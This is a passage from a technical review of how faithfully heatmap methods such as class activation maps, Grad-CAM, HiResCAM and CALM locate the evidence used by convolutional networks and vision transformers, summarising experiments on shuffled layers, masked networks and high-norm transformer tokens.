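| Shuffled | Shuffled | 74.07% |
| Shuffled | Normal | 73.74% |
| Normal | Shuffled | 23.49% |

The network trained with shuffling lost almost no accuracy when 54% of its layers were shuffled, scoring 71.44%, but accuracy fell to 57.05% when 77% were shuffled. Fan and colleagues also tried a version without randomness, in which they moved global average pooling earlier and replaced all later convolutions with fully connected layers. On ImageNet images reduced to 32 pixels, this version reached 46.05% accuracy, compared with 46.59% for the original VGG-16.

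The normally trained network did far worse when shuffling began only at test time, scoring 23.49%, slightly below the 25.61% of a simple network with one hidden layer. This is consistent with the permutation argument, which concerns the output of the last convolution. Here the shuffling comes before convolutions, which combine the values of all channels in a cell and its neighbours. If one channel responds to beaks and another to eyes, a later filter may respond when both are close together, and it stops responding when shuffling separates them.

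Normal networks rely on features being in the right place relative to one another. A heatmap is accurate only if the features are also in the right place relative to the image. If all channels shifted together, later filters would work as before, but the heatmap would be wrong.

The small images also make the result less striking than it looks. For an image 32 pixels wide, each of the last three convolutional layers in a standard VGG-16 outputs a grid of only 2 by 2 cells, so there is little spatial layout to destroy.

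On full-size ImageNet photographs, Fan and colleagues report similar accuracy only when they shuffle a much smaller share of the layers. For VGG-16, shuffling the last 8% of layers, which is a single convolutional layer, gave 73.51% accuracy, compared with 72.96% without shuffling. Shuffling the last 6% of layers in ResNet-50 lowered accuracy from 75.47% to 74.68%, and shuffling the last 2% in ResNet-152 lowered it from 77.66% to 76.64%. These results don't support a general claim about the last third of a network, but they do show that a classifier can be accurate without preserving the spatial layout in the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM usually uses.

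Their detection experiment separates recognition from localisation. They built an object detector on a ResNet-50 and trained it from scratch on PASCAL VOC, once normally and once with the last layer of the ResNet shuffled. Shuffling lowered mean average precision (mAP), the standard detection score, which measures whether boxes have the right label and fit the object, from 50% to 34%. The share of predictions with the right class but a badly placed box doubled, from 14.2% to 28.4%. The share with the right class, regardless of the box, barely changed, from 73.3% to 73.7%.

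The shuffled detector placed 45.3% of its boxes correctly, compared with 59.1% for the normal one, and did worst on small objects. Large objects fill much of the picture, so a box near the middle is often a good guess, but the detector may also have obtained location information from the channel values.

### Why heatmaps still find objects

Class activation maps succeed at finding objects even though training doesn't require the last layers to keep features in place. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) compared methods that locate objects after training on image labels alone. On ImageNet, the original class activation map scored 62.4, averaged over three types of network, and six other methods scored between 61.1 and 63.1. The maps most likely succeed because, as the previous section explained, a cell usually responds most strongly to the pixels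 beneath it. The network has this local structure when training starts, and the training objective doesn't specifically reward removing it.

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It applies the final weighted sum to each cell before pooling, which gives every cell its own predicted class. This amounts to making a class activation map for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and recording which class is highest at each cell. In more than 90% of images, at least one cell inside the human-drawn box got the correct class, though requiring only one cell is a lenient test. Of all the cells inside the boxes, ResNet-50 classified 33.7% correctly and ConvNeXt 58.3%.

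Karjauv then covered everything outside the box. ResNet-50's result barely changed, at 33.5%, which suggests that the evidence in the object's cells comes from the object. In EfficientNet, another convolutional network, the correct class won at least one cell outside the box in 55.3% of images. When Karjauv covered the object instead, the figure fell to 24.6%. One would expect this pattern if evidence from the object often reached cells beyond its box. For ResNet-50, the figure fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%, so the extent of the problem depends on the network. Karjauv advises caution with these comparisons because the covered images are unnatural.

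In another experiment, he trained a ResNet-18 on artificial images that each contained three to five symbols from 20 classes. The label named only one of the symbols, chosen at random. The network matched this label in about 26% of images, the best rate possible when guessing among the visible symbols. Yet 94% of the cells over symbols got a correct class. Symbols are much simpler than photographs, but the experiment shows that a useful layout can emerge from pooling and image labels alone.

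Pooling also affects how much of an object the map covers. *CAM Back Again*, a 2024 paper on locating objects with class activation maps, reports that channels active in a small area tend to have large weights, and uses this to explain why the map of a bird may highlight little more than its head. Averaging is a plausible reason for the pattern. A channel with the value 10 in two of 49 cells and 0 elsewhere has a mean of 0.41, while one with the value 10 in 20 cells has a mean of 4.1. To add equally to the score, the first channel needs a weight ten times as large, which makes its two cells ten times as bright on the map.

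### Cells that describe somewhere else

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, looked for the pixels that individual cells depend on. They chose one cell in the last 7 by 7 grid and changed the image in 500 small steps that pushed the cell's values in all channels towards zero. They took the pixels that changed most as the cell's sources.

In a ResNet-101 given a photograph of a bear, some cells depended on a small area such as the head or an ear, while others drew on much of the body and the background. The displacement was clearer in face recognition networks. In a shallower network, the cells in the top row depended mainly on the corresponding pixels. In two deeper networks, with 50 and 101 layers, the top-row cells drew on the middle of the face, so a heatmap that places their evidence at the top of the image would be wrong.

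Zhang and Günther conclude that maps based on enlarged activations are unreliable for deep networks. Their examples show that a cell can depend on pixels elsewhere, but they come from too few images to establish how often this happens or how far off heatmaps are as a result. After 500 steps, the changed image may also excite or suppress the cell through routes that mattered little in the original photograph.

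Two recent papers suggest that longer training can make local features worse. In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied 16 methods that train networks without labels. As training continued, the features kept improving for classifying whole images, but their performance at labelling each region of an image peaked and then declined. For one method, DINO, the decline also appeared when training and testing used the same image collection. The final network scored 4.0 points below the best earlier version on mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones. *DINOv3* (2025) describes the same pattern in large transformers and adds a term to the loss to preserve the local features.

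These networks were trained without class labels, so the results may not carry over to ordinary classifiers. Dai and colleagues also attribute the decline to features becoming harder to tell apart or less varied, not to features moving. Still, their results are a reason not to treat classification accuracy as evidence that the local features are sound.

### Position in the channel values

Averaging removes the layout of the grid but can keep information about position. Suppose a channel responds to a duck only when the duck is in the left half of the image. Its mean is high for a duck on the left and zero for one on the right, so the mean alone reveals the side, even if the channel's cells are shuffled.

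Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, showed how much information about position can survive in this way. They placed a small photograph in one square of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to identify which square contained it. The network ended in global average pooling, with one channel for each square. Its accuracy was 100% on grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 squares, with each of the three kinds of padding they tested.

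They then trained a version that shuffled the order of the channels after pooling. With zero padding, its accuracy at predicting position on the 7 by 7 grid was only 21.4%. Shuffling lowered object recognition accuracy much less, from 82.1% to 69.9%. The network's predictions of position therefore depended mainly on which channels were active.

These networks were trained to predict position, so they show what information can pass through pooling. To test whether ordinary classifiers contain position information, Islam and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and trained only a small additional layer to identify the square. This layer could also recover position from the frozen features.

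Some networks rely on this information too. Islam and colleagues studied a network that labels every pixel of street scenes. They ranked its 2,048 channels by how much mirroring the image changed each channel's mean. Setting the top 500 to zero lowered the mIoU from 74.0% to 64.7%, while setting 500 random channels to zero lowered it only to 70.5%. Labelling pixels depends on position far more than classification does, so a classifier may rely on these channels less.

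Such channels may explain the correctly placed boxes from Fan and colleagues' shuffled detector. They do not help a class activation map, which draws each value at the cell where it occurs and ignores what the channel implies about position. A network can therefore keep the duck's position through to its output while the heatmap shows the duck somewhere else.

### Making the location part of the model

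Kim and colleagues tried to give the map a firmer basis by including location in training. They object to the original method partly because the classifier's behaviour does not fully determine the map's values. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every class score changes the heatmap but not the probabilities.

The same argument applies to whole feature maps. In the original duck example, adding 1 to the weight of channel 2 for both duck and goose raises their scores from 1.25 and 1 to 1.75 and 1.5. The difference is still 0.25, so the probabilities stay the same and the classifier behaves exactly as before. But in the duck map, the bottom right cell rises from 1 to 3 while the top left stays at 4, so a faint spot becomes bright.

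Their alternative, class activation latent mapping (CALM), treats the location of the evidence as a latent variable, meaning an unknown quantity that the model must infer. The network has two outputs for each cell $z$. One is $h_z$, the probability that the cue for recognising the image is in that cell. The other is $g_{c,z}$, the probability of class $c$ if the cue is there. The probability of the class is then

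$$P_c = \sum_z h_z\, g_{c,z},$$

and the map for class $c$ consists of the individual terms $h_z\, g_{c,z}$. An ordinary classifier averages the scores of all cells and then applies softmax. CALM applies softmax within each cell and then takes a weighted average of the probabilities.

Suppose there are only two cells. The cue is in the left cell with probability 0.8 and in the right cell with probability 0.2. The left cell gives duck a probability of 0.9, and the right cell gives it 0.3. Multiplying the two probabilities for each cell gives map values of 0.72 and 0.06, which add up to the predicted probability of 0.78. Each value is the probability that the cue is in that cell and the class is duck.

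Nobody labels the location of the cue, so the more successful version of CALM generates its own targets with expectation-maximisation. Given that the correct class is duck, the left cell accounts for $0.72/0.78$, or 92%, of the probability, and the right cell for 8%. Training uses these shares as weights, so it raises $h_z$ and $g_{c,z}$ mostly in the left cell. It then recalculates the shares with the updated network.

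Kim and colleagues tested the maps on pairs of bird species that differ in at most three body parts, such as the head and wings. They subtracted one species' map from the other's and measured how well the difference picked out those parts. The table compares this version of CALM with the original map and the ordinary classifier behind it.

| Measure | Original | CALM |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the parts that differ between two bird species | 29.6 | 34.3 |
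| Locating whole birds | 61.1 | 52.5 |
| Classification accuracy, birds | 70.6% | 71.8% |
| Classification accuracy, OpenImages | 72.1% | 70.1% |
| Classification accuracy, ImageNet | 74.5% | 70.4% |

CALM was better at finding the distinguishing parts. It also did better when Kim and colleagues blurred the pixels each method ranked highest and measured how far accuracy fell, although its advantage on ImageNet was small. It was worse at locating whole birds, because a map of the distinguishing cue covers only part of the bird. Adding up the maps for all 200 species raised its score for locating whole birds to 65.4.

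Accuracy on ImageNet fell by about four percentage points. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the simpler final step, which leaves more of the work to the earlier layers. When the same model was trained more simply, without expectation-maximisation, it scored 27.3 at finding the distinguishing parts, worse than the original map, and its accuracy on birds fell to 59.6%. The benefit therefore depends on both the training procedure and the latent variable.

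CALM does not solve the permutation problem either. Its class probability is a sum over cells, so applying the same permutation to the cells of $h$ and $g$ moves the map without changing the prediction. The results on birds suggest that its cells usually stay close to the right pixels, but as in an ordinary classifier, that depends on the convolutions that compute them.

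## How Grad-CAM highlights regions the network did not use

Even if every cell describes the pixels beneath it, Grad-CAM can still highlight a region the network did not use, because it applies a single weight per channel to every cell. That weight is the average of the channel's gradients. The later layers may treat cells in the same channel very differently, and the average loses those differences.

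### One weight for every cell

Take a photograph with one duck in the top left and another in the bottom right. The last convolutional layer has a single channel, which responds to ducks, and a fully connected layer without a bias turns its four cells into the class score. That layer has a separate weight for each cell:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

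The score is $3 \times 1 + 3 \times 0 = 3$, and all of it comes from the top left. The bottom right cell could hold 0 or 100 and the score would still be 3.

The gradient of the score at each cell equals the weight there, so the average gradient is $1/4$. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by this average, while multiplying each cell by its own gradient gives a different map:

$$L_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L_{\text{cell by cell}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

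The Grad-CAM heatmap gives both ducks the hottest colour, although the network used only one of them. Other weights cause different errors. Each pair in the table gives the values for the top left and bottom right cells.

| Weights | Score | Grad-CAM after ReLU | Cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 3 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 3 and 0 |
| 2 and −1 | 3 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 6 and −3 |
| 1 and −2 | −3 | 0 and 0 | 3 and −6 |

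In the second row, the bottom right duck lowers the class score, but the Grad-CAM map is the same as in the first row. In the third row, the average gradient is negative, so the final ReLU sets the whole map to zero, including the top left cell that raises the score.

Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this fault in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. They point out that each channel's contribution to a Grad-CAM map must have the same pattern as its feature map, or that pattern with the signs reversed, so it can't be bright in one place and dark in another where the channel is equally active. Real networks have hundreds of channels, and their errors may partly cancel.

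### Multiplying cell by cell

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM (high-resolution class activation mapping), leaves out the average:

$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)}\, A_k(x,y).$$

HiResCAM uses the same gradients as Grad-CAM, so it takes no more computation. Despite its name, its maps have the same resolution as Grad-CAM's.

For a network that ends in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM gives an exact account of the last grid. The class score of such a network is

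$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{x,y} \sum_k w_k^c(x,y)\, A_k(x,y),$$

where $w_k^c(x,y)$ is the weight that connects channel $k$ at cell $(x,y)$ to class $c$. The gradient at a cell is this weight, so $H_c(x,y)$ is the amount that the cell adds to the score. The cells of the map sum to the score minus the bias. A cell is positive only if its channels together raised the score, which is the guarantee that Draelos and Carin prove. It applies to a map from the last convolutional layer.

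Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map if the network averages each channel before its single fully connected layer. Every cell of a channel then has the same weight, $w_k^c / Z$, where $Z$ is the number of cells, so both methods give the original class activation map divided by $Z$.

The guarantee does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers. Suppose such a network computes the score from two cells with values $a$ and $b$ as

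$$S = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b).$$

With $a = b = 1$, the score is 1. A small change to either cell does not change the score, so both gradients are zero and the HiResCAM map is blank, even though setting both cells to 0 would lower the score to 0. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with a guarantee for every architecture and layer. For sensitive uses, they recommend a network that ends in a single fully connected layer, with or without pooling before it.

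Like HiResCAM, LayerCAM gives every cell its own weight, but it replaces negative gradients with zero before multiplying them by the activations (*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, 2025). If one channel adds 2 to the score at some cell and another subtracts 3, HiResCAM gives that cell −1 and the heatmap leaves it dark, whereas LayerCAM gives it 2. LayerCAM therefore avoids highlighting cells with no connection to the score, but it can highlight cells that lower the score overall.

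### The less faithful map looks better

Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, using 1,449 validation photographs with outlines of objects from 20 classes. They modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 by replacing the global average pooling with a small convolutional layer, followed by one fully connected layer. Without this change the two methods would have produced identical heatmaps.

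They first measured the distance between each heatmap and the true contributions of the cells. HiResCAM's distance is zero by definition, because in these networks its map is the list of true contributions. Grad-CAM's average distance on the ResNet ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. These distances confirm that the maps differ, but they don't measure how often Grad-CAM would lead a viewer to the wrong object.

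Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the human-drawn outlines of the labelled objects slightly more than HiResCAM's did, with a mean overlap of 31.8% versus 29.1% on the ResNet and 29.4% versus 28.9% on the DenseNet. Draelos and Carin warn against treating such overlap as evidence that an explanation is correct.

The HiResCAM paper suggests that a faithful map's overlap with the object can help to judge the network, and it takes HiResCAM's low overlap as a sign that the networks it tested made some use of the surroundings. That is plausible, but overlap is also low when a network relies on a small part of the object, such as a bird's head.

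In another experiment, 42 online workers compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps for 250 combinations of image and class. Five workers answered each question without knowing which method had produced which map. They more often chose the Grad-CAM map as the larger one in 16 of the 20 classes, as the smoother or rounder one in all 20, and as the one more focused on the labelled object in 18. For dogs, 53% of answers to the question about focus favoured Grad-CAM and 26% favoured HiResCAM.

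Someone choosing between the methods by eye would therefore probably prefer Grad-CAM, even on networks where its map is provably inaccurate. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging spreads the heat over more of the object. This can help outline objects, but it misrepresents which regions the network used.

Grad-CAM's highlighting can also spread to the wrong object. Draelos and Carin show two chest CT scans in which a network predicted a lung abnormality. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs in both, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might reject a network that was using the right organ. These are chosen examples, so they show that the error can happen in medical images but not how common it is.

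### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

For most photographs, nobody knows which regions a network used, so there is no correct map to compare with Grad-CAM's. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) avoided this problem by building a classifier that cannot use the bottom of its input.

The test network is VGG-16 without its last pooling layer, so a grid of 14 by 14 cells feeds directly into the first of three fully connected layers. In that layer, all weights from the bottom nine rows of the grid were fixed at zero before the network was trained on ImageNet, and they stayed at zero during training. The filters still respond to whatever appears in those rows, but those responses can't affect the class scores.

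The fifth row is the lowest one still connected. Its receptive fields are centred at pixel 71.5, counting from zero at the top of the image, and are 196 pixels tall, so they end at pixel 169. The 54 rows of pixels below that, 24% of the image, cannot affect the output.

This masked network still classified images reasonably well. Its top-1 accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask, and its top-5 accuracy was 87.0%, against 90.4%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop in accuracy was small because ImageNet photographs usually show the object near the centre.

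They then made two sets of images, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. For the first set, STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. For the second, STACK-GEN, they had the image generator DALL·E 3 draw one animal on top of another of the same kind, then cropped the pictures so that the lower animal was mostly in the unseen part. The second set avoids the visible seam between the two photographs in STACK-MIX images.

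For a heatmap $\Lambda$, they measured the heat in the unseen part as

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{bottom 54 rows}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared values. The table gives the average of $100\mu$ and its spread for each of the eight methods they tested. A correct map would score 0.

| Method | What determines the weights | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
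|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients and higher derivatives | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| XGrad-CAM | Gradients averaged in proportion to activation | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Score-CAM | Class score when the channel's map masks the image | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Opti-CAM | Search for the mask with the highest class score | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
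| Ablation-CAM | Fall in class score without the channel | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| EigenCAM | Main pattern shared by the feature maps | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each cell | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The square root makes these scores larger than ordinary percentages. A uniform map would score $100\sqrt{54/224}$, or about 49, although the unseen part covers only 24% of the image. A map with Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 has about 5% of its squared heat there, which is much less than a uniform map would have, but there should be none. EigenCAM scores slightly worse than a uniform map. It doesn't use the class score, so the mask has no direct effect on how it combines the feature maps.

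Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM weight channels without gradients, yet they also highlight the unseen part, so the problem is not limited to methods that average gradients. Any method that gives a channel one weight for the whole grid will highlight an unused cell if the channel is active there and has a positive weight, unless other channels cancel it out. In the duck example, XGrad-CAM bases the channel's weight on its actual contribution but then divides that contribution equally between the two ducks.

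The experiment makes the fault easy to see, so its scores may not be typical. Each image has a second animal in the part the network cannot see, and this animal activates the same channels as the first. An ordinary VGG-16 also has no band of weights fixed at zero, so its averages would usually mix large and small weights. On the other hand, the score counts only heat over the bottom 54 rows of pixels and leaves out heat over the disconnected cells higher up, which also contribute nothing.

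Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes a well-known sanity check from 2018, which replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and tests whether the heatmap changes. But a Grad-CAM map can depend on the weights as a whole and still highlight cells that have no connection to the output.

### What the theorem proves

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analysed a much simpler network, with one convolutional layer with a ReLU, a max-pooling layer and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid are zero, which disconnects those cells from the output. All other weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. They proved that if the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is above zero at every cell whose image patch is not entirely black, including the disconnected cells. The lower bound on the expected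 value rises with the brightness of the patch and the number of filters.

The expectation is an average over many random networks, so the theorem does not imply that every such network highlights the unseen half. For any one cell, the weighted sum of the channels is as likely to be negative as positive, because the linear layer's weights are centred on zero. Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones, so the average is positive.

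The theorem also applies only before training and only with a single linear layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks stay close to their initial weights during training under certain conditions, but the masked VGG is a trained network with three fully connected layers. The evidence for trained networks therefore comes from the experiment. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2025) repeats the theorem and the results, and again gives the restriction to initialisation as the main limitation.

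### A second test with grids of photographs

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) independently found the same fault in other networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. They arranged four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, with the same class at the top left and bottom right. They ran each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classifier, so the bottom right photograph could not influence the score of the top left one.

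Rao and colleagues made 2,000 such maps per method and reported results for VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the class when explaining the top left classifier. That classifier has gradients only in its own quarter of the combined grid, but Grad-CAM averages them over all four quarters and applies the result everywhere. LayerCAM did not have this problem, and neither did Gradient × Input, which multiplies each value by its gradient. At the last convolutional layer, Gradient × Input is the same calculation as HiResCAM, and there they found almost no heat outside the correct photograph. They attribute the remaining heat to the enlargement of the map.

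Rao and colleagues also passed the four photographs through the convolutional layers together, so that receptive fields could cross from one photograph into the next. Each classifier still used only the cells over its own photograph. Gradient × Input did well at the last layer, but the earlier the layer they applied it to, the more heat fell on neighbouring photographs, because some of the information in the correct cells had come from those neighbours.

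### Correct cells, uncertain pixels

In the masked VGG, Taimeskhanov and colleagues had to disconnect nine of the 14 rows of cells, or 64% of the grid, to hide only 24% of the image from the classifier. The five remaining rows lie over roughly the top third of the image, but their receptive fields reach far below it.

HiResCAM gives zero to every disconnected cell, so its enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image. Only 24% of the image cannot influence the score. The other 37% is covered by disconnected cells but can still influence the score through the connected cells above them. HiResCAM can never highlight this 37%, whatever the photograph shows there.

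Suppose the network recognises a duck partly by its feet, and the feet are just below the connected rows. Cells in the fifth row may respond to the feet, and HiResCAM would then correctly mark that row as the source of the score. The map would show heat above the feet but none on them. The effect is probably smaller than the 37% suggests, because pixels near the edge of a receptive field usually have little influence. Still, the network may have used pixels in a region that HiResCAM leaves blank.

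HiResCAM correctly identifies which feature-map cells contributed to the score, at least when a single fully connected layer follows them, but it does not show which input pixels gave those cells their values.

### Which networks have the fault

The fault disappears when the network averages each feature map before classifying, because all cells of a map then have the same gradient. If a single linear layer follows the pooling, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer reduces to the original class activation map.

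Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks with this design, and EfficientNet also has it. ConvNeXt adds a normalisation step between the pooling and the linear layer, so its score is not an exact weighted sum of the cells, but the gradients within a channel are still equal. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore agree on the last layer of most convolutional classifiers in current use. The fault does affect VGG-16, AlexNet and any newer network that sends its last grid into fully connected layers without averaging each channel first.

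The fault returns at earlier layers, even in a ResNet. The convolutions after such a layer mix neighbouring cells, and their ReLUs are active only in some places, so the gradients differ from cell to cell. Grad-CAM's averaging is harmless at the fifth stage of ResNet-50 but can highlight unused cells at the fourth. This complicates the case for using the fourth stage to get a finer grid. HiResCAM avoids the averaging, but its guarantee does not hold at the fourth stage.

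Object detectors are another case because they compute a separate class score for each proposed box, mainly from the features in and around it. A Grad-CAM map for one animal could therefore highlight others of the same species. *On Thin Ice* (2025), which examines a detector for animals in aerial photographs, uses HiResCAM and LayerCAM instead. The stated reason is that these methods avoid averaging over the grid and so locate small, faint or partly hidden animals more precisely.

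The choice between the two methods sometimes makes little difference. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) applied both to images made from computer programs and found the maps so similar that it used only Grad-CAM for its measurements, though it predicts larger differences at intermediate layers.

The averaging step remains standard. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches it as part of the method and recommends the last convolutional layer as the usual choice. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) calls Grad-CAM a standard baseline but criticises the averaging because it produces coarse maps that miss small or faint features. That criticism concerns detail, but Grad-CAM can also highlight the wrong region. In the masked VGG, part of the heat was over an animal that the network could not use.

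## Heatmaps for vision transformers

Convolutional networks mostly keep features in place because each filter combines only neighbouring cells. Vision transformers, introduced in 2020 and now standard in image recognition, don't have this restriction. Their heatmaps can therefore misplace evidence more easily, and in some widely used models they regularly do.

### Patches, tokens and self-attention

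A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, so a 224-by-224-pixel image gives a 14-by-14 grid. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds numbers that encode the patch's position. Many models also include a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and gathers information for the classification. A stack of layers then updates all the tokens. Each layer has a self-attention step, in which tokens exchange information, and a small fully connected network that processes each token separately.

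For self-attention, every token produces a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each of them a list of numbers. To update a token, the layer compares its query with the keys of all tokens, turns the results into weights with softmax, and takes the weighted sum of the values. Leaving out a scaling constant, the calculation is

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i .$$

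Self-attention sums over every patch, so a token can draw on the whole image from the first layer on. The formula doesn't include distance, and only the position embeddings added at the start encode where each patch was. A token's place in the grid therefore identifies the patch it started from, though the token can also contain information from elsewhere in the image.

Attention in a vision transformer can leave more evidence for an object over the background than over the object itself. In an image with one duck patch and one water patch, a channel might have the value 4 for the duck and 0 for the water. If the water token gives the duck patch a weight of 0.9, its output is 3.6. If the duck token weights both patches equally, its output is only 2. Transformers soften this effect by adding each output to the token's previous value, which gives 6 for the duck and 3.6 for the water. This addition,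 called a residual connection, favours the original location but does not guarantee that the evidence stays strongest there.

### Maps made from tokens

To draw a heatmap, software puts the tokens back in the grid of patches, treating each token as a cell and each of its numbers as a channel. Some transformers average their patch tokens and then apply a single weighted sum, so the original class activation map formula applies unchanged. *CAPE* (Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used this formula for both a ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin V2-B.

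When a vision transformer classifies from the class token, the patch tokens from its last layer have no effect on the class score, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM gives a blank map. Grad-CAM has to use patch tokens from before the last self-attention step, which can still influence the class token.

Many researchers instead draw the class token's attention weights $a_i$ in the last layer. This attention map is the same for every class, so it is not strictly a class activation map. It also leaves out the values $v_i$, and a token with a large weight contributes little if its value is small. In their review, Eshghi and colleagues warn that attention alone is not an explanation, and they list aligning tokens with pixels among the problems that remain difficult.

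### Tokens that stop describing their patch

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found isolated bright spots in the attention maps of several transformers, often on plain background. They studied these spots mainly in DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels. The spots coincided with tokens of unusually large norm (the square root of the sum of a token's squared numbers). In the largest DINOv2 model, most tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had one above 150. These large-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. They tended to lie on patches that looked much like their neighbours.

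To find out what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on them. One predicted the position of a token's patch, another reconstructed the patch's pixels, and others classified the whole image from a single token.

| Test on DINOv2 | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Average error in position | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Error in reconstructing pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 |
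| Classification accuracy, ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Classification accuracy, aircraft types | 17.1% | 79.1% |

The high-norm tokens held less information about their own patch and more about the whole image. The difference was small on ImageNet but very large for aircraft types. Darcet and colleagues propose that large transformers learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store global information. A bright spot in an empty sky could then mark a token used for storage rather than anything of interest in the sky. Such spots also dim the rest of the heatmap, because the highest value gets the hottest colour.

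To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues trained the models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and can serve as storage. With four registers, the high-norm tokens disappeared from the patches and computation rose by less than 2%. They then ran LOST, which finds objects from patch features without labels, on PASCAL VOC 2007. The share of images with a correctly placed box rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2, and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III, which learns from class labels. For OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, it fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. LOST used OpenCLIP's value vectors, which were already largely free of the spots.

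### The search for a cause

Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the tests on more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) and also found these tokens in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, so size cannot be the only cause. They also found bright spots in an attention map of a DINOv2 model where the tokens had ordinary norms, so checking the norms will miss some of these artefacts.

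*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) traces how the high norms arise within a trained network. In one OpenCLIP model, the high norms appeared after the fully connected part of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons had consistently large activations at the affected tokens. Jiang and colleagues could move the high norms to any patch they chose by changing the activations of a small set of such neurons.

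They used this control to test whether a high-norm token loses its local content. CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, often misclassifies an object when someone writes another object's name on it. The text caused this error on 50.5% of a set of such images. Moving the high norms onto the patches with the text lowered the rate to 7.5%, about as low as painting over the text. This is stronger evidence than the linear models provide, because the intervention removed the effect of the patches' content.

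Jiang and colleagues used the same neurons to repair models without retraining, by adding one untrained token and moving the high norms into it. LOST's score for DINOv2 on PASCAL VOC 2007 rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers. Deleting the neurons' activity instead cut one OpenCLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds registers to an already trained model and trains a small part of its weights to match cleaned-up features from the original.

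Neither repair explains why training produces these tokens. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high norms are a symptom of a broader problem. They scored each patch by the cosine similarity between its token and the class token, then checked whether the highest-scoring patch was inside the human-drawn box around the object. For ResNets, they compared each cell with the average of all cells. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images in which the highest-scoring patch was inside the box.

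| Training | ResNet | Transformer | Transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| Captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |
| No labels (DINO) | 71.1 | 45.3 | not tested |

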